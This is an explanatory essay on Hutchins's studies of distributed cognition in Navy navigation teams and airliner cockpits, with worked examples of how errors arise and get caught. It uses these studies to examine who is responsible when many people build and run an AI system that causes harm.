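# Distributed cognition in ship navigation and cockpits as a model for understanding AI systems

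## What is distributed cognition, and what has it to do with responsibility for AI?

Distributed cognition is the view that a cognitive process, such as remembering or calculating, can run across several people and their instruments, so researchers should study the group and its tools as one system. The cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed it from fieldwork aboard US Navy ships and in airliner cockpits. On a ship's bridge, he watched a team of sailors work out the ship's position, each doing a small part of the job. He also described how the task of remembering landing speeds in a cockpit is spread across two pilots, a printed card and movable markers on a dial.

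AI systems resemble ship navigation and cockpits in at least one respect. Many people build, test and run an AI system, each knows part of it, and perhaps nobody knows the whole. When the system does harm, a good description of how knowledge was divided among the builders and operators may help us decide who is responsible, or it may only help us explain how the harm happened.

### One method, a larger unit

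Hutchins recounts in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) that he boarded a Navy ship in November 1980 to learn what the operators of its steam plant knew. He went up to the bridge for his last few hours, partly for fresh air, and became interested in the navigation team. When he began a proper study in 1984, he was still focused on how individuals think. He saw how much it mattered that the team's members shared the thinking among themselves only after his first period at sea.

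Cognitive scientists study the mind as something that processes information. They usually ask how a person represents information, transforms it, combines it with other information and passes it on. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins asked nearly the same questions about a larger unit of analysis, which is the thing whose workings one wants to explain. He chose the whole cockpit rather than one pilot. This choice changes which events count as steps in the process, though it doesn't deny that pilots have minds. A number spoken aloud, or a card propped where both pilots can see it, is now part of the remembering itself.

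A representation is anything that carries information for later use, such as a spoken number, a line on a chart, a marker on a dial or a memory. Hutchins uses "computation" to mean passing such information from one medium to another, with each new representation depending on the ones before it. This doesn't require a computer. He kept the definition broad so that one vocabulary would cover what happens inside people's heads and what happens between them. Because the definition is so broad, one can accept that a group computes without accepting that it thinks. In *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, Blomberg finds it apt to describe the navigation team's work as a computation, then asks what would make it a cognitive process as well.

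*The cultural ecosystem of human cognition* (Hutchins, 2013) uses a queue as a simple example of distributed cognition. Each person who enters a shop stands behind the last person in line, so the line records the order of arrival. Nobody has to memorise it, since the shop assistant need only serve whoever is at the front, and any customer can see who came before whom. When people leave, whether or not they have been served, they drop out of the record, which Hutchins treats as a kind of forgetting. A person's place in the line is the representation, and the computation turns the order of arrival into an order of service. This works only because everyone sees the line as a queue, whereas the same row of people at the edge of a parade would not record who arrived first.

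*Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000) lists several ways a process can be distributed, and an airport queue shows all of them. The process is spread across the members of a group. It combines something in people's heads, the habit of seeing a line as a queue, with things outside them, such as ropes and painted lines. It also extends over time, since whoever set up the ropes in the morning still shapes the queue in the afternoon.

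Hutchins suggests that a cockpit crew and its instruments together may, in some respects, be much easier to study than one person. A psychologist who wants to know how a person remembers something has to infer it from behaviour, usually in a task built for the purpose. An observer in a cockpit can watch much of the remembering happen, because she can read the card, hear the number and see where the marker sits. But the pilots' own memories are also part of the system, and Hutchins concedes that he cannot tell how good they are or how long they last. This is a problem for questions of responsibility, because what a particular person knew at the time is often what we most want to find out, and an observer cannot read that off the instruments.

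In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins also makes the stronger claim that a group will have cognitive properties that depend on how it is organised and that one could not predict from knowing its members. He compares this with the division of labour, where the way people organise their work can affect what a group gets done far more than any one worker's strength. The comparison makes the claim plausible but does not prove it, so most of the evidence has to come from his detailed studies of ships and cockpits.

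Distributed cognition is easy to confuse with the extended mind, a thesis about individuals. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook. He looks up the address of a museum and walks there, just as Inga, whose memory is sound, recalls the address and does the same. Because Otto always carries the notebook and trusts it, Clark and Chalmers conclude that the entry is already one of his beliefs before he looks it up. They allow that another person, such as a waiter who knows one's favourite dishes, might play the notebook's role. Even then, Blomberg points out, the system still has one individual at its centre. Hutchins does not assume a centre. Some systems have one, some have several and some have none, so one has to examine each system to find out. If Otto's notebook is wrong, we can at least question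 Otto about it, but a navigation team may have no such obvious person to question.

Hutchins also insists that distributed cognition is a perspective on all cognition, not a special kind of it. Experiments can test particular claims made from within this perspective, but they cannot refute the choice to adopt it. If he is right, the perspective alone cannot settle who deserves blame, and one would also need a view about what blame requires.

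### Senses of responsibility

"Responsible" has several meanings, and arguments about AI often shift between them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished them with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. He got drunk every night of his last voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he maintained that the winter storms were responsible. The courts found him responsible for his negligence and for the loss of life and property. He was also morally responsible for the deaths.

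The captain's duty to keep people safe is a role responsibility, meaning that he has to answer for their safety because of his post, whatever he knows. He had this duty before the ship left harbour. His remark about the storms concerns only causes, since storms can sink a ship but nobody can sensibly blame them. The courts imposed legal liability, which exposes a person or company to punishment or damages. Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of blame or praise for an action or outcome. The captain's story is clear partly because all of these fall on one man, while in a large organisation they tend to fall on different people.

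Companies that build AI now have to assign role responsibility deliberately. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets part of the EU code for general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different uses. Under the code, a developer must define and allocate four responsibilities for large-scale risks: overseeing them, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work on them, and providing assurance. The code also requires the developer to give the people in these posts staff, money, computing power and access to information and knowledge, evidently because a job title alone does not guarantee that someone understands the system.

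Legal liability can depend even less on what anyone knew. The EU has had rules on defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024 (European Commission, *Liability for defective products*). Member states must write the new directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It will affect firms that sell AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a firm that sells an agent under its own brand will have to compensate people the agent injures, even if nobody was at fault, but will not be liable for money the agent loses.

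Criminal law also sometimes does not require fault. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), the philosopher Antony Duff cites an English offence of letting polluting matter into controlled waters, which a person can commit even if she has no way of knowing it. Duff thinks it unjust to convict her, because a conviction condemns her as a wrongdoer. His objection has much less force against an order to pay compensation, which need not condemn anyone.

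Duff also distinguishes owing an answer for a harm from being to blame for it. If I drive into your parked car, you may fairly demand an explanation before you know whether I did anything wrong. If the steering failed although I had maintained the car well, I can tell you so, and I am not to blame. Owing an answer for a harm creates a presumption of blame, which a good enough answer removes. Much of the responsibility that comes with a role is responsibility to answer, so the person who owns a risk at an AI company can expect to be the first one asked for an explanation.

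### What a responsible person has to know

Philosophers usually place two conditions on moral responsibility. The first is that the person had enough control over what she did. The second, called the epistemic condition, is that she knew, or could and should have known, what she was doing and what might follow.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates this condition with the case of John, who presses a button on the wall of a fitness centre, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. John caused the injury and nobody forced him to press the button, yet it seems wrong to blame him. But if John worked there, had thrown away the operating booklet without reading it, and there was a sign above the button warning what it did, his ignorance would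 seem to be his own fault. Most philosophers think that kind of ignorance does not excuse him, or at least not completely.

Philosophers disagree about what this condition requires. Some hold that John must have foreseen the kind of event that occurred, a fall and a broken arm. Others require only that he foresaw that somebody might get hurt. A developer who expects a new model to cause some harm, but has no idea what kind, would escape blame on the stricter view but perhaps not on the looser one.

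The other disagreement is about ignorance. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from an earlier act that the person knew was wrong at the time. On this view, John would be to blame for his ignorance only if he knew he ought to read the booklet when he threw it away. People seldom neglect things so knowingly, so they would be to blame far less often, in AI companies or anywhere else. To say that someone "should have known" is to assume that this view is too strict, which is the common position but a contested one.

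### When nobody foresaw the harm

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to rank the patients on its waiting list. The staff who collected the training data know that one clinic's records stop halfway through a year. The engineers who connected the system to the hospital's software know that the system treats a missing record as a sign of good health. Neither fact alarms the people who know it, but the combination puts a number of sick patients at the bottom of the list, and one of them dies. Everyone involved is in something like John's position, since each did ordinary work without knowing what it would set off. Yet if they had pooled what they knew, they could have foreseen the death.

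This case is invented, but real ones are similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The software had errors, the company tested it poorly, the error messages were cryptic, and nobody followed up the first accident reports properly. Several people could have acted differently, but Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, concluded that one could hardly place the blame on a single person. Philosophers call this difficulty in assigning responsibility the problem of many hands.

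In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the less people can control or intervene in what a complex machine does, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. The result is a responsibility gap, where it seems that someone should be held responsible for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for it. This is worse than the problem of many hands, where the responsible people may exist but be hard to identify, though the two can look much the same from the outside.

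Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the dispute in Europe over who should answer for harm, including harm done while a company is still testing a system. The EU has withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability. Jahangir and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss how hard it is to assign responsibility along the chain of firms that build and supply these systems.

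Lawmakers could decide who pays the dead patient's family, and the hospital could name an official who must explain what happened. Whether anyone deserves blame is a separate question, with two answers to test. The first is that someone can be responsible because of distributed understanding, in which different people each hold a part and no one holds the whole. On this view, the staff between them knew all the facts needed to predict the death, and somebody, perhaps a manager or the organisation itself, could and should have brought those facts together.

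On the second answer, an account of who knew what only explains how the system works and why it failed. If nobody put the facts together, nobody knew what they jointly implied, and blame requires someone who knew or should have known. Philosophers who want to prevent such cases sometimes require in advance that at least one person properly understand the system, which is called the tracing condition. Much of the disagreement is about how far "should have known" extends, and in particular whether it can cover what a person's colleagues knew.

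## How does a navigation team fix a ship's position?

If a sailor sights a lighthouse due north of the ship, the ship must be somewhere on a line running due south from the lighthouse. On a chart, this is called a line of position. A second landmark gives a second line, and the point where the two cross is the fix. One person can easily do this geometry, and for most of a voyage one person does all the navigating. Hutchins (1993), in *Learning to navigate*, explains that whenever a naval vessel is not tied up or at anchor, someone aboard keeps a plot of the ship's past and projected movements, sometimes for months. Near a port, or anywhere else with little room to manoeuvre, the calculations may be too much for one person, and a team takes over.

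### Hutchins's fieldwork

When Hutchins began studying these teams in 1984, he was a civilian psychologist at a Navy research centre in San Diego. Two earlier projects had gone well enough that he could study whatever he liked, and his post helped him get aboard ships. He had also navigated racing yachts. Button (1997), in *Book Review*, is sceptical of the theory in *Cognition in the Wild* but admires its account of the teams' work, and doubts that anyone unable to navigate could have written it.

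Hutchins went to sea on a series of ships, as he recalls in *Navigating US Navy Ships*. Seifert and Hutchins say in *Learning from Error* that they took notes on all their voyages, made long audio recordings of the teams on two ships, and recorded both audio and video on a third. They observed real operations, not simulations. Much of *Cognition in the Wild* is about a helicopter carrier that Hutchins calls the USS Palau. He changed the names of the ship and its crew, but he transcribed all the dialogue from recordings of actual events.

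The recordings are important because Hutchins's argument often depends on who gave which number to whom, and when. The pseudonyms make his account harder for an outsider to check. A contributor to *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a thread on the gCaptain forum, offers an informal check. The contributor saw the work done on Navy bridges between 1972 and 1987 and says Hutchins explains it clearly and correctly. That experience qualifies the contributor to judge his description of the procedure, but not necessarily his theory.

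### One cycle, step by step

When a Navy ship enters or leaves port, its navigators take up stations known as Sea and Anchor Detail. On the Palau this team had up to ten members, and Keller and Bazerman (1996) report in *Review Symposium* that it usually fixed the ship's position every three minutes. The officers steering a ship may give orders more often. On the approach to Seattle in 1980, Hutchins counted 61 engine and helm commands in 75 minutes, or two to three per three-minute cycle.

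*Career Trajectory Through Different Roles* lists four connected areas where the team worked: the charthouse, the pilothouse and a sighting position on each side of the ship. The people at the sides could see the land but had no chart in front of them, while the plotter drew the lines on the chart and did not need to look at the land.

The plotter begins each cycle by choosing three landmarks from the chart that the crew should be able to see from where he expects the ship to be. He wants them in well-separated directions, because bearing lines that cross at a narrow angle make a poor fix. Shifting one line by 50 yards moves the crossing by 50 yards if the two lines meet at right angles, but by nearly 150 yards if they meet at 20 degrees.

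Two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, receive the names of the landmarks by phone. Each must match a name to a tower or light he can see. He doesn't need to know why the plotter chose the landmark or where it is on the chart.

Hutchins suggests that in this step people may match the chart to the world directly. The sociologist Bruno Latour, who reviewed the book in the same symposium as Keller and Bazerman, disagrees, noting that engineers and cartographers put some of the landmarks at the tip of Point Loma, by the harbour entrance, for sailors to find on the map. If Latour is right, the bearing taker's job is easy partly because of work by people who were never aboard. A full list of contributors to the fix would have to include them and would be much longer than a list of the team.

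Each bearing taker then aims an alidade, a telescopic sight mounted over a compass scale. The ship's gyrocompass, which uses a spinning wheel to find true north, keeps the scale aligned. When a teammate gives the signal over the phone, the bearing taker reads the landmark's direction in degrees clockwise from north, so due east is 090. Seifert and Hutchins observe that the bearing may be only three digits to him. He knows what the team will use them for, but he can do his job without picturing a direction.

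A bearing taker has to read each bearing at the right moment. At 10 knots a ship moves between five and six yards a second, so the bearing of a landmark 500 yards off to one side changes by about two degrees in three seconds, while the bearing of a landmark dead ahead hardly changes. Two bearing takers share three landmarks, so one of them must take two sightings in succession, and the order in which he takes them can affect the fix. The recorded bearing doesn't show how long he waited to take it.

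The bearing taker remembers the bearing until the phone line is free, then reports it. The recorder, on the bridge, writes it in the bearing log and repeats it aloud for the plotter. The recorder has to hear the digits correctly and enter them against the right landmark, but he doesn't need to see the landmark or know how the plotter will draw the line. Meanwhile, another sailor measures and records the water depth under the ship, which the team can compare with the depth printed on the chart.

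Some of these representations last much longer than others. The number on the alidade's scale is gone as soon as the bearing taker turns to another landmark, whereas the log and the chart remain. According to *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, the records show which post a reading came from, but not explicitly who did the task. When people swap jobs, only they know who did what. An investigator might find a wrong bearing in the log and still have to ask around to learn who read it. Latour mentions that Hutchins also looked at the legal requirements for these records when they are used in a lawsuit.

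The plotter turns the digits back into a direction using a hoey, a protractor with a movable arm. He sets the arm to the reported bearing, lines the instrument up with north on the chart, slides it until the arm passes through the printed landmark, and draws a line along the edge. He can do this without knowing what the landmark looks like or whether haze made it hard to see.

He repeats this for the other two bearings. Two lines are enough to give a position, but the team always uses three, because two nonparallel lines cross somewhere even if one is badly wrong. Three lines usually form a small triangle instead of meeting at a single point. If the triangle is small enough, the plotter assumes the ship is inside it and marks the fix. If it is large, at least one line is probably wrong.

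Finally, he works out where the ship will be next. He measures the distance from the last fix, which also gives him the ship's speed, and extends the track along its heading. A nautical mile is about 2,000 yards and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour, so a ship covers about 100 yards in three minutes for every knot of speed. The plotter can therefore take the distance in yards, drop two zeros and read off the speed in knots. A ship that has moved 1,000 yards is making about 10 knots. (The exact distance at 10 knots is 1,013 yards, a difference too small to matter here.)

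AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of a 1990 chapter by Hutchins, lists other ways to get the same answer. The plotter can do the algebra on paper or use a calculator, a nautical slide rule, or a nomogram, a printed diagram that reduces a calculation to lining up points on scales. Hutchins argues that the simpler methods give the plotter an easier task, such as measuring a distance and dropping two zeros, rather than amplifying his ability to calculate. The plotter can use the three-minute rule without knowing why it works, because whoever devised it worked that out long ago.

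The plotter uses the projected position to choose the landmarks for the next round, and the cycle starts again. The navigator, who is an officer, and his assistant supervise the work and interpret the results for the people steering. They may understand every job on the team, but Bazerman points out that nobody is aware of everything happening at a given moment. Even the navigator works mostly from what others have written on the charts and in the logs. He can also compare the fix with positions from the radar and satellite readings the team tracks. The gCaptain contributor adds that a second team, in the ship's combat information centre, plots the position by radar at the same time and can take over if fog hides the landmarks.

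Navigation does not require so many people. Hutchins compares the Palau's team with traditional navigators in Micronesia, who cross open ocean without charts or instruments. A Micronesian navigator tracks his progress by picturing how an island to one side of his route moves against the points where stars rise and set. The island may be below the horizon, or may not exist at all. Hutchins argues that the same terms can describe what both traditions compute, although they represent it very differently. If so, how much of the task one person understands depends partly on a culture's methods and tools, and a different method could leave far more of it with a single navigator.

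### A misread bearing

In an invented example, the plotter uses three landmarks, each 2 nautical miles (about 4,050 yards) from the ship. One is due north, one is 60 degrees east of north, and one is 60 degrees west of north. One of the bearing takers reads the northern landmark as 003 instead of 000, but the other two bearings are correct.

The plotter draws the line through the northern landmark three degrees off. At the ship, 4,050 yards from the landmark, the line is off by 4,050 × sin 3°, or about 212 yards. The other two lines still cross at the ship's true position, so the three lines form a triangle with sides of roughly 240 to 250 yards and the ship at one corner. If the plotter marks the centre of the triangle as the ship's position, he will be wrong by about 140 yards, which the ship covers in 25 seconds at 10 knots. An error of half a degree would have shifted the line by only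 about 35 yards.

The plotter can see from the size of the triangle that something is wrong, but not which of the three lines is wrong. To find out, he has to compare the fix with his projected position or the depth, or ask for the bearings again.

Now suppose the bearing takers read all three bearings perfectly, but the compass makes every bearing three degrees too high. Each line passes 212 yards from the ship, always on the same side for an observer facing the landmark. The lines again form a triangle with sides of about 245 yards, much like the first, but this time the ship lies more than 200 yards outside it. A plotter who marks the centre as the ship's position will be wrong by about 280 yards.

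Navigators have long known of this trap. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Instantaneous Position Plotter and Course Indicator* (1908) warns that the centre of the triangle is a reasonable guess only when the landmarks are about equally far away and spread evenly around the ship. When the compass is at fault, the true position is either to the right of all three lines or to the left of all three, as seen when facing each landmark. Its distance from each line is proportional to the landmark's distance.

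But a navigator can apply this rule only if he already suspects the compass. The two triangles in the example look almost the same on the chart, though a sailor's slip caused one and a machine caused the other. Anyone who wants to blame the bearing taker for a bad fix therefore needs evidence from outside the chart. Seifert and Hutchins found surprisingly high rates of error in the teams they watched, although the teams caught and corrected virtually all of the errors.

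### Losing the gyrocompass

The Palau was entering San Diego harbour when its engineers reported that they were losing steam. The ship lost propulsion, and as its power failed it also lost its gyrocompass. It still had enough speed to carry it along the channel, so the navigation team had to keep fixing its position. Latour contrasts the navigators, who have to finish the calculation even without steam, with the shoppers studied by the anthropologist Jean Lave, who do arithmetic while shopping but give up on a problem when they cannot solve it.

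Without the gyrocompass, a bearing taker could no longer read a landmark's true direction from his scale. He could still measure its direction relative to the bow of the ship, which is called a relative bearing. To turn this into something the plotter could draw, the team had to know which way the bow was pointing, and for that they had only a magnetic compass. A magnetic compass needs two corrections. Deviation is the error caused by the ship's own iron and equipment, which changes with the ship's heading and which the crew look up in a table. Variation is the angle between magnetic north and true north, which depends on where the ship is and which the chart gives. The sum for each bearing was therefore:

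true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

Easterly corrections count as positive and westerly ones as negative, and if the total comes to 360 or more, one subtracts 360.

Suppose the magnetic compass shows a heading of 338 degrees, the deviation is 3 degrees east and the variation is 14 degrees east. A bearing taker reports a landmark 50 degrees clockwise from the bow. The sum is 338 + 3 + 14 + 50 = 405, and subtracting 360 gives a true bearing of 045. The plotter then sets the hoey to 045 and draws the line as usual.

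Leaving out the deviation would give 042 for this landmark and put the other two bearings off by three degrees as well. The three bearings would then form the second kind of triangle described above, with the ship outside it. A mistake in adding up one relative bearing would produce the first kind. So the failure gave the team more work and more possible mistakes, some of which would be hard to tell apart on the chart.

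The sum is simple, but three landmarks meant doing it three times for each fix, while the ship was moving and other people were talking. Starting afresh for each landmark takes three additions each time, or nine for the whole fix. But the first three numbers do not depend on the landmark. As long as the heading holds steady, a person can add them once to get the ship's true heading, 355 degrees in the example, and then add each relative bearing to that, for a total of five additions. Two people can also split the work, with one correcting the heading while the other adds the relative bearings.

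### A division of labour nobody planned

The team settled into this division of work after about thirty lines of position, or ten fixes at three lines each. At first, the plotter and the recorder, who shared the arithmetic, added whatever numbers they had to hand, in an order that changed from one line to the next. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, describes this early stage as a rather chaotic search through different ways of doing the calculation and sharing it out, and says the final arrangement looks like just what one would hope a designer would produce.

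Hutchins concludes that nobody designed the team's division of labour. In his account, each man adjusted to what his own part of the job seemed to require, and the division of labour followed from these adjustments without anyone reflecting on it. Suppose the recorder has just worked out the true heading for one landmark when the relative bearing of the next comes in. He can save two additions by using the heading again. If the plotter then notices that the recorder keeps needing a corrected heading, he may start to have one ready. Each is only trying to save effort or keep up, but the recorder's shortcut gives the plotter a reason to change what he does, and the plotter's help makes the shortcut easier to repeat.

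This also suggests why the team's arrangement was good and not just stable. Part of the sum was the same for all three landmarks, so anyone trying to avoid repeating himself would tend to calculate that part separately. In a task where saving one's own effort made more work for someone else, the same kind of adjustment might well have led to a worse arrangement. The Palau incident shows that a group can organise itself efficiently without a plan, but one incident cannot show how often groups do.

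Some of what the team used already existed. The Navy had long known how to correct a magnetic compass, and Hutchins accepts that parts of the team's response seem to have been deliberate. He thinks it was mainly the way the men divided the thinking among themselves that arose without reflection.

The evidence for it is the order of events. The recordings show what the men said as they worked on each line, and so when the pattern appeared. If somebody had designed the arrangement, we would expect to hear him propose it or give instructions before the others adopted it. Hutchins argues that the organisation clearly found the solution before any of its members did, and that the men may have understood it only after they had started using it.

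The weak point is that people can plan without speaking. The plotter might have seen early on that the heading should be a separate step and quietly worked towards it, and a recording might not show this. But to design the whole arrangement, he would also have had to get the recorder to go along with it, and it would be odd to do that entirely by hint under that kind of pressure. Asking the men afterwards might not settle the matter either, because someone who has learned a good method by using it can easily remember it as the plan.

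Button's main complaint about *Cognition in the Wild* is that one could remove all the talk of computation and cognition from Hutchins's descriptions of the team's work and lose nothing. Sociologists were already asking how people coordinate a division of labour, and Button does not see what the vocabulary of cognitive science adds to their answers. This is fair for the bearing takers and the plotter, since one can follow every step of the fix cycle without calling it a computation. It seems less fair to the analysis of the breakdown, because to see why the final arrangement was efficient, one has to treat the team's work as a sum and ask which parts each man was doing.

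One can accept that analysis without saying that an organisation "discovered" anything. Two men changed how they worked until their separate habits fitted together, and neither had chosen the result. If the new arrangement had contained a systematic mistake, such as always leaving out the deviation, an investigator might have found that no one had decided to work that way. The navigator would still have been answerable for the ship's position because of his post, but whether anyone was to blame would depend on whether somebody on the bridge knew enough to notice the mistake.

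## How does a cockpit remember its speeds?

A navigation team recalculates the ship's position every three minutes, but an airline crew preparing to land looks up a few speeds about half an hour before touchdown and must still have them right when the aircraft slows down. Hutchins used this task to argue that memory can be a property of a whole cockpit. His example is the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized airliner with two pilots.

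### Why the speeds change

The shape of an airliner's wing suits fast flight. At low speed the same wing cannot hold the aircraft up, so pilots extend slats from its front edge and flaps from its rear edge. The effect follows from the equation for lift:

lift = ½ × air density × speed² × wing area × lift coefficient

The lift coefficient measures how much lift the wing's shape and its angle to the air produce. In level flight, lift has to equal weight. A pilot who slows down can maintain lift by raising the nose, but beyond a certain angle the wing stalls and the aircraft loses height, which is very dangerous near the ground. Slats and flaps enlarge the wing and raise its lift coefficient, so the aircraft can fly more slowly before it stalls.

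Each wing setting therefore has its own minimum speed, which includes a margin above the stall speed. An MD-80 weighing 122,000 pounds needs at least 227 knots with the slats and flaps retracted, 177 with the slats out, and 152 with the slats out and the flaps at 15 degrees. It lands at 128 knots with the flaps at 40 degrees.

These speeds depend on weight. Because lift grows with the square of speed, the minimum speed grows with the square root of weight. In an example from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, an aircraft that is 21 percent heavier needs 10 percent more speed to lift off (1.1 squared is 1.21). The same rule covers landing, since the landing speed is generally a fixed percentage of the stall speed. Loads differ and engines burn fuel, so the crew must find the speeds again for every landing.

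Pilots cannot avoid the problem by flying faster, because an aircraft landing at twice the speed needs about four times the distance to stop. The Flight Safety Foundation found that "high-energy" approaches, broadly those flown too fast or too high, helped cause 30 percent of 76 landing accidents and serious incidents between 1984 and 1997. Pilots also cannot extend the flaps early, because fast air puts heavy loads on the flaps. They have to make each change close to the minimum speed for the current flap setting, so they need to know that speed when the time comes.

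### From the weight display to the flap handle

One pilot flies the aircraft while the other, the monitoring pilot, handles the radio and the checklists. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while the crew still has time to spare, the monitoring pilot reads the aircraft's weight from a display on the centre panel. In Hutchins's illustration, it is 121,600 pounds. She takes a booklet with one card for every 2,000 pounds, opens it at 122,000, and props it where both pilots can see it. Each card lists the speeds for its weight, so she can find the right speeds without doing any arithmetic.

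She then reads the speeds aloud. Each pilot has an airspeed dial with four movable markers on its rim, called speed bugs, and slides them to 227, 177, 152 and 128. The pilot flying repeats the numbers as he hears them, which gives her a chance to correct him.

Ten or fifteen minutes later the aircraft begins to slow. As the needle nears the marker at 227, the pilot flying calls for the slats, and the monitoring pilot moves the flap handle to the matching label. Near 177 he calls for the first flaps, and near 152 for the landing flaps. Before moving the handle, she should check that the speed suits the requested setting. Hutchins thinks the airlines probably divided the job this way so that the pilot flying could keep his hands on the controls, and that the extra check was a side effect.

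On the final approach, a checklist requires each pilot to compare the markers on their own dial with those on the other pilot's dial and with the card. Each pilot then answers aloud that the markers are "set and cross-checked".

By this point the same few speeds have taken several forms, which differ in how long they last and who can use them:

| Representation | How long it lasts | Who can use it |
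|---|---|---|
| Weight display | Changes continuously as the engines burn fuel | Both pilots |
| Booklet of speed cards | The working life of the aircraft | Whoever opens it |
| Card propped open at one weight | Until someone turns the page | Both pilots, at any time |
| Spoken speeds and calls for flaps | Only while someone is speaking | Both pilots, without looking |
| Markers on the dials | Until someone moves them, normally for one approach | Each pilot on the nearer dial, and on the other by looking across |
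| A pilot's own memory | Unknown | That pilot alone |

The open card also records which weight the crew chose, so anyone can check it later. Speech is the least durable form, but a pilot can hear it while looking at something else.

### From recalling a number to looking at a needle

Without markers, the pilot flying would have to remember that the slats must be out by 227 knots, find 227 on the scale, and compare it with the needle. With a marker at 227, he can forget the number and only has to see whether the needle is close to the marker. He still has to remember what each of the four black pointers stands for, because the dial has no labels for the wing settings.

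Each dial also has an orange marker, the "salmon bug", which shows the target speed. On the final approach, the monitoring pilot must speak up whenever the speed is more than 5 knots from the target. The base of the marker covers about 10 knots on that part of the scale, so if the needle is pointing at any part of the base, the speed is within 5 knots of the target. She can check this by looking, without subtracting one number from the other.

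Pilots found this use for the marker themselves; its designers had not planned it. An engineer who worked on the dial for the Boeing 757 and 767 told Hutchins that the specifications did not give the width of the marker's base. The drawings showed the base fitting between the large ticks on the scale, which are 10 knots apart, so that it would be easy to find but never hide more than one tick.

A designer who doesn't know about such a use can easily destroy it. In the 1990s, manufacturers were replacing round dials with "tapes", vertical scales that move past a fixed pointer. Hutchins writes in *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow* that the tapes gave an accurate speed but looked much the same whether the aircraft was fast or slow, and usually did not show its whole range of safe speeds. A pilot had to look straight at the tape and read it. Many pilots disliked the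 tapes without being able to say why, and at least one fatal accident had been linked to a crew losing track of its speed while using one. The pilots' memories were presumably no worse than before, but pilots could no longer do as much of the task at a glance.

### A card 10,000 pounds too light

Suppose the monitoring pilot misreads 121,600 pounds as 111,600 and opens the booklet at 112,000. The landing speed on that card will be roughly:

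128 × √(112,000 ÷ 122,000) ≈ 123 knots

This is about 5 knots too low. The marker that should be at 227 will be 9 to 10 knots too low, because the error is proportional to the speed. Picking the neighbouring card by mistake would have changed the landing speed by only one knot. If the correct landing speed is 30 percent above the stall, a common margin, the error cuts that margin to about 25 percent. The aircraft would probably land safely, but with less room for a sudden gust or a steep turn.

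Most of the crew's checks would only repeat the mistake. The monitoring pilot says "123", the pilot flying repeats "123", and both set their markers to that speed. Repeating the number would expose a slip such as 132 for 123, but here both pilots have correctly copied a wrong number. When they cross-check, the two dials match each other and the card, so both pilots can truthfully answer that the markers are set and cross-checked.

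The later calls are also measured from the wrong speed. At 500 feet, the monitoring pilot reports how far the speed is from the target. If the crew has set the orange marker to the landing speed on the card, a report of "plus four" means 127 knots, which is a knot too slow even though the call makes it sound slightly fast. The aircraft could slow to 118 knots, 10 below the correct landing speed, and the needle would still be touching the marker.

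Pilots could catch the mistake by comparing the weight on the card with the weight display, which is only a few inches above it. Hutchins points out that another check may prompt this comparison. Some airlines require both pilots to confirm that the slats are out before slowing any further, and a pilot who glances at the card for the minimum speed may notice the weight as well. Whether this happens depends on how busy the pilots are and whether they feel that things are going well. An experienced pilot might also notice that the speeds are low for such a heavy aircraft, but a difference of 5 knots is easy to miss.

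In his later paper, Hutchins gives the general rule that detecting an error depends on comparing representations of the same thing that come from different sources or processes. Both pilots set their dials from the same card, so the dials are not separate sources. The weight display is a better source, though it is not fully independent either. Gauges measure the fuel, but the weight of the loaded aircraft without fuel typically comes from the airline's dispatchers. If they sent a figure 10,000 pounds too low, the display would agree with the card, and comparing the two could not reveal the error. A ship's plotter has a similar problem when the compass is wrong.

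### What crews actually do

Hutchins gave what he calls a somewhat stylised account of a landing, because an account of a real one would have had too much technical detail for readers who do not fly. He based it on a major airline's operations manual, more than 100 flights as an observer in airliner cockpits, recordings of crews in simulators, interviews, and his own training as a pilot. He never saw a crew fail to work out and set its approach speeds. But he could not name the manuals, which were confidential, and we can learn from a stylised account which checks are available to a crew, but not how often crews make them properly.

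*Distributed Cognition in an Airline Cockpit* (Hutchins and Tove Klausen, 1996) analyses a recording of three airline pilots flying a realistic simulator of an older aircraft that needed a flight engineer. While climbing after take-off, the crew asked air traffic control for a higher altitude. The controller agreed and told them to climb quickly. The first officer repeated the new altitude over the radio, the captain said he had not caught the last part, and the first officer told him.

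This episode shows how a crew can repair a gap in one person's knowledge. Everyone in the cockpit listens to the radio, although only one of them has to answer it, so more than one person remembered the instruction and the captain could get it back by asking. Hutchins and Klausen also stress that each crew member knows what the others should be doing, and knows that they know it too. Hutchins observes that if the pilot handling the radio does not answer a controller, a colleague can learn something from the silence. The speed card, by contrast, cannot react when somebody fails to read it. The episode involved only one crew in a simulator, however, so it cannot show how often such repairs succeed.

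In the late 1980s, a major airline began requiring this kind of redundancy. A pilot who set a new target altitude had to announce it and point at the display until the other pilot read it aloud. By Hutchins's count, this doubled the opportunities to detect an error from four to eight. The number of errors detected may not have doubled, because pilots can perform a check without paying attention.

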